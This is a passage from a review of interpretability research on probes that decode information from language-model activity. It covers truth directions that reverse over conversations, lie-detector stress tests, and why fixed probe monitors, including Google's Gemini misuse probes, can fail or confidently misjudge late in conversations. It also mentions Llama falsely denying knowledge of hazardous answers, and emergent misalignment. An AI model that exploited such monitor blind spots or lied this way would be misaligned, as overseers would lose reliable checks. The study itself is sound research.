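Even if decoding accuracy really did fall after the reasoning, the model could still have the information, because the vectors at the source's description stay the same however long the reasoning is, and attention can still reach them. In a separate experiment on Qwen without the reasoning, Pradhan and Goley added noise to the words of the description and then restored the clean activity in one place at a time. In the lower layers, restoring it at the description recovered the most of the original estimate. Restoring it at the position that produces the answer became more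 effective only around layers 46–52 of 64. The decoder at the end of the prompt already worked at layer 8, so a property can become decodable near the end of the text many layers before the activity there determines the answer.

### Before and after post-training

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, reports the kind of cell that is missing from the reasoning study, but compares two versions of a model rather than two positions. A base model has learned only to continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, partly by having it imitate example conversations. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions on whether a German text was written by a human or an AI.

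At each layer, Laubrock trained a decoder on one version and tested it on the other, and compared the result with a decoder trained and tested on the same version. Each version's activity was standardised separately, which removes shifts in the average. The measure was

d′ = √2 z(AUC),

where z is the inverse of Φ. A score of 0 is chance, and in the earlier model d′ equals 2|aᵤ| cos θ / σ, so it is proportional to the strength of the signal along the decoder's direction.

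At the positions of the text itself, moving a decoder to the other version reduced its performance by an average of at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last position, where the answer forms, the average loss was between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. For a decoder that starts with an AUC of 0.92, a loss of 0.15 would lower the AUC to 0.90, a loss of 0.7 to 0.82, and a loss of 1.9 to 0.52.

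Many of the scores at the text positions were at the maximum, which can hide a change in how the information is encoded. Short chat messages were the most informative test because they were harder to classify. The largest loss at their text positions was still only 0.16, so the contrast with the last position seems real.

Decoders trained and tested on the same version of a model still worked at the last position after post-training, so much of the failure to transfer between versions came from a changed code. But in four of the six model families, these decoders did worse after post-training than before on at least one set of texts, so some of the information had also become less readable at that position. In the smallest model, for example, d′ fell by 0.90 for textbook summaries.

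Laubrock also tested where the change affects the answers by copying activity from one version into the other, using the textbook summaries and two models with checkpoints saved between post-training stages. At layer 16 of 32, copying the vectors at the text made almost no difference to the answers, while copying the vectors at the question and answer cue that follow the text transferred the whole difference between the versions.

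The vectors at the text may still matter. By layer 16, attention in the layers below has already passed information from the text to later positions, so replacing the text's vectors there may come too late. In one of the two models, copying the text's vectors at lower layers did transfer part of the difference.

### Few studies test every position against every other

Full position-by-position matrices for transformer language models seem to be rare, and none of these 2026 studies includes one. Zacharopoulos and colleagues know of no earlier work that used even the layer-by-layer form to study word order in large language models.

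Aligning the texts is harder than computing the matrix. At a single layer, a text of 100 tokens needs 100 decoders and 10,000 scores per fold, fewer than a brain recording with 200 time points. But the fortieth token may be a noun in one text and a comma in another, so a decoder for that position would learn from a mixture of unrelated points in the texts. Templates solve this problem, as in the agreement sentences. Conversations do too, because they can be aligned by turn, and researchers have tested decoders trained on one turn by applying them to another.

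In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Klassert (2026) trained decoders to predict whether a program written by a language model would pass its tests. For Qwen3-Coder, separate decoders at the first token of the response, the first and last tokens of the code, and the last token of the response had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.90. Klassert then trained a single decoder on random positions in a stretch at the end of each response and tested it on other random positions in the same stretch. The AUC fell from 0.90 when the stretch covered the last 0.1% of the response to 0.82 when it reached back to the start of the code.

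The last figure averages over many cells, so it has several possible explanations. If all positions used the same code, the mixed decoder should do at least as well as a separate decoder at the least informative position. It did worse than all four separate decoders, which could mean that the code changes along the program. But the middle positions may carry less information than the four Klassert tested separately, or their varied tokens may add noise. Training a decoder on the last quarter of the program and testing it on the first, alongside new decoders for each quarter, would help separate these explanations.

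Some studies have already collected the data needed for a full matrix. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) studied a diffusion model, which starts with gaps in a text and revises its guesses for all of them over 32 steps. Each gap stays in the same place, so the steps can serve as the time axis. Lu saved the model's activity at every step and trained decoders to identify the missing word's part of speech. At the last step, a decoder shared by all the steps was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 58.6% for a decoder trained for that step alone.

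This similarity suggests a stable code, but a shared decoder can also combine several codes, as in the four-unit chain, and it has more training data. Testing each step's decoder on the other 31 steps would give a 32 × 32 matrix from activity that Lu has already recorded.

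## Conversations: when a direction for truth reverses

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model represents truth during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, they trained a decoder before the first turn and tested it after later ones. At the start, the decoder scored true answers above false ones. After a conversation about the model's consciousness, it scored false answers on that subject above true ones. The same happened after a conversation about chakras.

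### One decoder, many turns

Most of the experiments use Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. All the questions are yes-or-no, and "yes" is the true answer to half of them. Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", cover basic science and the model's identity. Topic questions are about the subject of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" Qualia are subjective conscious experiences.

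The researchers ran each question through the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as though the model had given that answer itself. They recorded the residual stream at the answer token, which gave one vector for the true answer and one for the false answer, regardless of which the model would have chosen. They fitted the decoder, a logistic regression, to 90% of the generic questions and kept the rest for testing. They then asked questions after successive turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply, and turn 0 is an empty prompt.

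They summarise the results with a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)].

Here φ is the decoder's score, aᵢ⁺ is the true answer to question qᵢ, and aᵢ⁻ is the false one. The table gives a worked example with invented scores for two questions.

| | True answer, turn 0 | False answer, turn 0 | Difference | True answer, later | False answer, later | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
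| Question 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | −3 | 1 | −4 |
| Question 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Margin | | | 5 | | | −3 |

The margin turns negative even though the decoder still ranks the answers to the second question correctly. A negative margin therefore doesn't mean that the ranking has reversed for every question.

Shifting all the scores equally changes neither the margin nor the AUC. During the consciousness conversation, the scores for true and false answers both drifted towards "false", but the order of the answers also reversed, which a uniform shift cannot explain.

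### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues first used a three-turn prompt. The user says it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two example questions with wrong answers follow. The decoder from turn 0 separated true from false answers much less well after the first turn, and by the end it ranked false answers above true ones. A decoder for ethical and unethical answers also reversed. The model's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

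The decoder may have learned which answer the model is expected to give. In an ordinary chat, this is also the true answer. Let t be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let e be +1 for an expected answer and −1 for an unexpected one. Suppose that the activity along the decoder's direction is

αt + βe.

At turn 0, e equals t, so true answers score α + β. On opposite day, e equals −t, so they score α − β, which is negative if β is larger than α.

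The researchers therefore retrained the decoder on generic questions from both settings, without changing which answers counted as true. The expected answer was true in one setting and false in the other, so a decoder that relied on whether an answer was expected would be wrong half the time. They used the retrained decoder for the main experiments on conversations.

### Consciousness and chakras

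Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had written the replies. The first was part of a published exchange with another model about whether that model was conscious. In the second, the model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god.

The margin for generic questions stayed positive and fairly steady throughout. The margin for topic questions became negative in both conversations. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

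| Questions | Accuracy, empty prompt | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The researchers tested whether the replaying mattered by holding the consciousness conversation again with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as possible. The topic questions reversed in much the same way.

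The representation could also change back. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin shifted back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. In another test, the researchers added a final turn to the chakras conversation in which the model criticised its earlier replies. The topic margin recovered much of its loss but stayed below zero.

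Stories changed the margin much less than the conversations did. After the model appeared to write a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about the story hardly changed. It changed somewhat more after a story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious.

Truth became reliably decodable at about layers 24–26, and the direction was reversed on the topic questions from there through most of the later layers. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a similar but weaker change, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little. The direction also reversed in the opposite-day conversation in Qwen3 14B, a model from another developer. The researchers couldn't test Qwen3 14B on the consciousness conversation because the model answered only 52.2% of those questions correctly even with an empty prompt.

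They also tried contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels and looks for a direction that gives consistent results for a question's two possible answers. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of the generic questions correctly in an empty prompt. After a long conversation, many of these directions did worse than chance even on generic questions.

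### Steering at different turns

Researchers can also steer a model, which means adding a direction to its activity to influence its answers. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token before the answer that predicted whether "Yes" would be correct. Steering along it made the model answer "Yes" more often in an empty prompt, but "No" more often after the chakras conversation. For the consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after the conversation.

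An intervention that works at one turn may therefore have the opposite effect at another. But this direction came from a different token, so the experiment doesn't show whether the truth decoder's direction affects the model's answers.

### The missing rows

In a temporal generalisation matrix with turns as its time axis, this study mainly fills the row for the decoder trained at the start. That row is slightly mixed because the opposite-day examples in the training data come from a later turn of a different conversation. The study has no decoders trained after the conversations on consciousness and chakras, so almost the whole diagonal is missing.

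Two late decoders would be particularly useful, one trained on generic questions and one on topic questions, both after the last turn. The table shows the expected results if the researchers' labels stay unchanged.

| What changed | Start decoder on late generic questions | Start decoder on late topic questions | Late generic decoder on late topic questions | Late topic decoder on late generic questions |
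|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code for truth, in all questions | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| The code for the topic only, by 90 degrees | Works | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| The model's assessment of the topic | Works | Below chance | Below chance | Below chance |

The results for the first two columns are already known. The start decoder still works on generic questions but is below chance on topic questions, which matches only the last row. Results for the other two columns would test the interpretation in that row.

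Testing the late topic decoder on more topic questions would reveal much less. For every consciousness question, the researchers labelled the denial of consciousness as the true answer, so a decoder could score well by detecting denials, without any information about truth.

Even the full matrix could not distinguish a change in the model's assessment from an exact reversal of the code for the topic alone, because every cell would look the same in both cases. The difficulty arises because the researcher's label stays fixed while the model's may change. As with an intervening noun in the agreement task, the same code may now carry a different value. The meaning of the question can also change. If the model is playing a conscious character, "you" in "Do you experience qualia?" may refer to that character, and "Yes" is then correct within the fiction.

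The missing rows are easier to interpret when the conversation determines the label. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) decoded whether a user had supplied enough information for a task. They trained decoders on single questions and tested them on 1,661 points in 423 conversations. In three of four models, these decoders had AUCs of only 0.20–0.55 in the middle and late layers. New decoders trained on other conversations reached 0.925–0.935 across the four models, so the information was still decodable, but the direction for the label had turned by 57–81 degrees from the one for single questions.

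The new decoders may rely on something fairly simple, though. A classifier that only counted the words in the user's messages reached 0.91, because later turns usually contain more of the required information. When Kamiński and colleagues compared conversations at the same turn, the decoders again did no better than the word-count classifier.

### Did the assessment change?

The simplest interpretation is that the conversation changed which answers the model represents as true. This is plausible because *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that a statement's score on a truth decoder depends on the sentences before it. Moving the representation of a premise along the decoder's direction also changed the score of a related conclusion. But irrelevant sentences affected the scores too, so a changed score does not always reflect a sensible inference.

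*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why context might matter. In the paper's one-layer model, a direction for truth developed because true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones, so the direction helped the model predict what came next. A long run of false claims could therefore lead a model to predict more of them. But this mechanism alone should also affect generic questions, which stayed fairly stable in Gemma.

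If the assessment really changed, the model should use the new claim in further reasoning and defend it when challenged. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) ran such tests on models that had received further training. One kind of training produced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, behaves badly in many other ways. After this training, Llama 3.3 70B defended false claims in 56% of challenges and reasoned from them in 82% of follow-up questions.

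Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a new truth decoder on that version, since the code for truth might have moved. The cosine between the old and new directions was only about 0.58. On the new decoder's scale, where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the scores of false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities had still risen by 0.28, so the change was more than a rotation of the code. Similar tests at each turn of Lampinen and colleagues' conversations would show whether the changes there are also more than a rotation.

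### Is the model playing a role?

Lampinen and colleagues favour a different interpretation, in which the representation follows the role the model is playing. If so, the direction should reverse quickly when the speaker changes, a replayed conversation should reverse it as well as a live one does, and a story presented as fiction should have less effect. They observed all three results.

The argument between two copies is weaker evidence than it seems, because each speech sets a role and adds new claims in that role's favour. An assessment based on the most recent claims would also swing back and forth. The stories separate role from content better, although their content also differed from that of the conversations.

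Sturgeon and colleagues' results count against a simple version of this reading. When a system prompt, which sets instructions before a conversation, told Llama to be a historical figure, the model took on that identity in every test. Yet false claims that the person would have believed did not move into the range of true statements. Sturgeon and colleagues put these claims in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues put the answers in the model's own. That doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the results did not change significantly when Sturgeon and colleagues scored the claims in the model's turn instead.

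A Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle of a model into the words it makes more likely in the output, could also help. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) gave an unmodified Qwen3-8B a false fact in its prompt, followed by text from another model that treated the fact as true. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the lens far more often than when there was no fact in the prompt. Such words might also appear while Gemma claims to be conscious if it is only playing a role, but they should be rare if its assessment has changed.

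### Did the decoder ever measure truth?

The decoder may instead have learned something that usually accompanies truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier decoders had learned to detect obedience to instructions. They asked for the answer to a sum to be written in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of these decoders scored below chance on Llama 3.3 70B.

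Other shortcuts depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained decoders on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. The AUC was close to 0 in layers 4–10 of a 32-layer Llama model, but the decoders worked in the middle layers. That shortcut is unlikely to explain Lampinen and colleagues' result, because their reversal continued into the late layers.

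If the decoder was at fault, a better one should keep its sign throughout the conversation, even while the model's answers change. Such a decoder may exist. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that decoders trained on ordinary truths scored only about 0.55 on two unusual kinds of lying, one of them agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. A decoder trained on all the kinds together did well on each. So a model may have a general direction for truth even when a decoder trained on some kinds fails to transfer to others.

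Von Klinski and colleagues trained a decoder on plain facts and on questions where the model was told to answer incorrectly, as on opposite day. It scored at least 0.90 when three models, including Gemma 3 27B, played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Lampinen and colleagues' retrained decoder reversed in Gemma 3 27B despite similar training. Either long conversations have an effect that a one-line role does not, or the difference comes from the questions, the training data or the token the decoder reads. Applying von Klinski and colleagues' decoder to the chakras conversation would be a good test.

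### Fixed decoders as monitors

Some developers use decoders to monitor models in operation, because reading activity that the model has already computed takes very little extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes decoders that Google uses to detect attempts to misuse its Gemini models for cyberattacks. Decoders trained on short inputs worked poorly on long ones. New designs worked better on long inputs but only partly solved the shift to conversations with several turns. These decoders detect misuse rather than falsehood, so the reversal of a truth direction does not directly apply to them.

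The reversal would be more serious than a loss of accuracy for a monitor that looks for falsehoods. In the chakras conversation, a fixed decoder would tend to label false claims as true and true claims as false. Kramár and colleagues reduce errors by sending uncertain cases to a language model, but a reversed decoder can be wrong with high confidence, and those cases would never be sent.

A fixed threshold can also fail when the ranking is good. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested decoders on replies in which Llama falsely denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. A decoder at the middle layer ranked these lies well, but with its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, it caught none of the lies. A decoder at layer 20 ranked them mostly backwards, with an AUC of 0.12.

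The supervised decoder's classification of generic facts remained stable, so a fixed decoder of this kind could still detect ordinary falsehoods late in a conversation. Some of that stability may come from the choice of layer, which Lampinen and colleagues based partly on how well the decoder classified generic questions in the conversations they were testing. The stability also offers little protection on the topic under discussion, where the user is most likely to rely on the model's claims. A monitor tested with generic questions would have passed while misjudging the claims about chakras.

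A better check would be to score the same claim in an otherwise empty prompt and compare the two scores. A large difference would show that the conversation had changed how the model represents the claim. This check would work for claims about chakras or the vacuum of space, but not for claims whose truth depends on the conversation, such as what the user asked for earlier.
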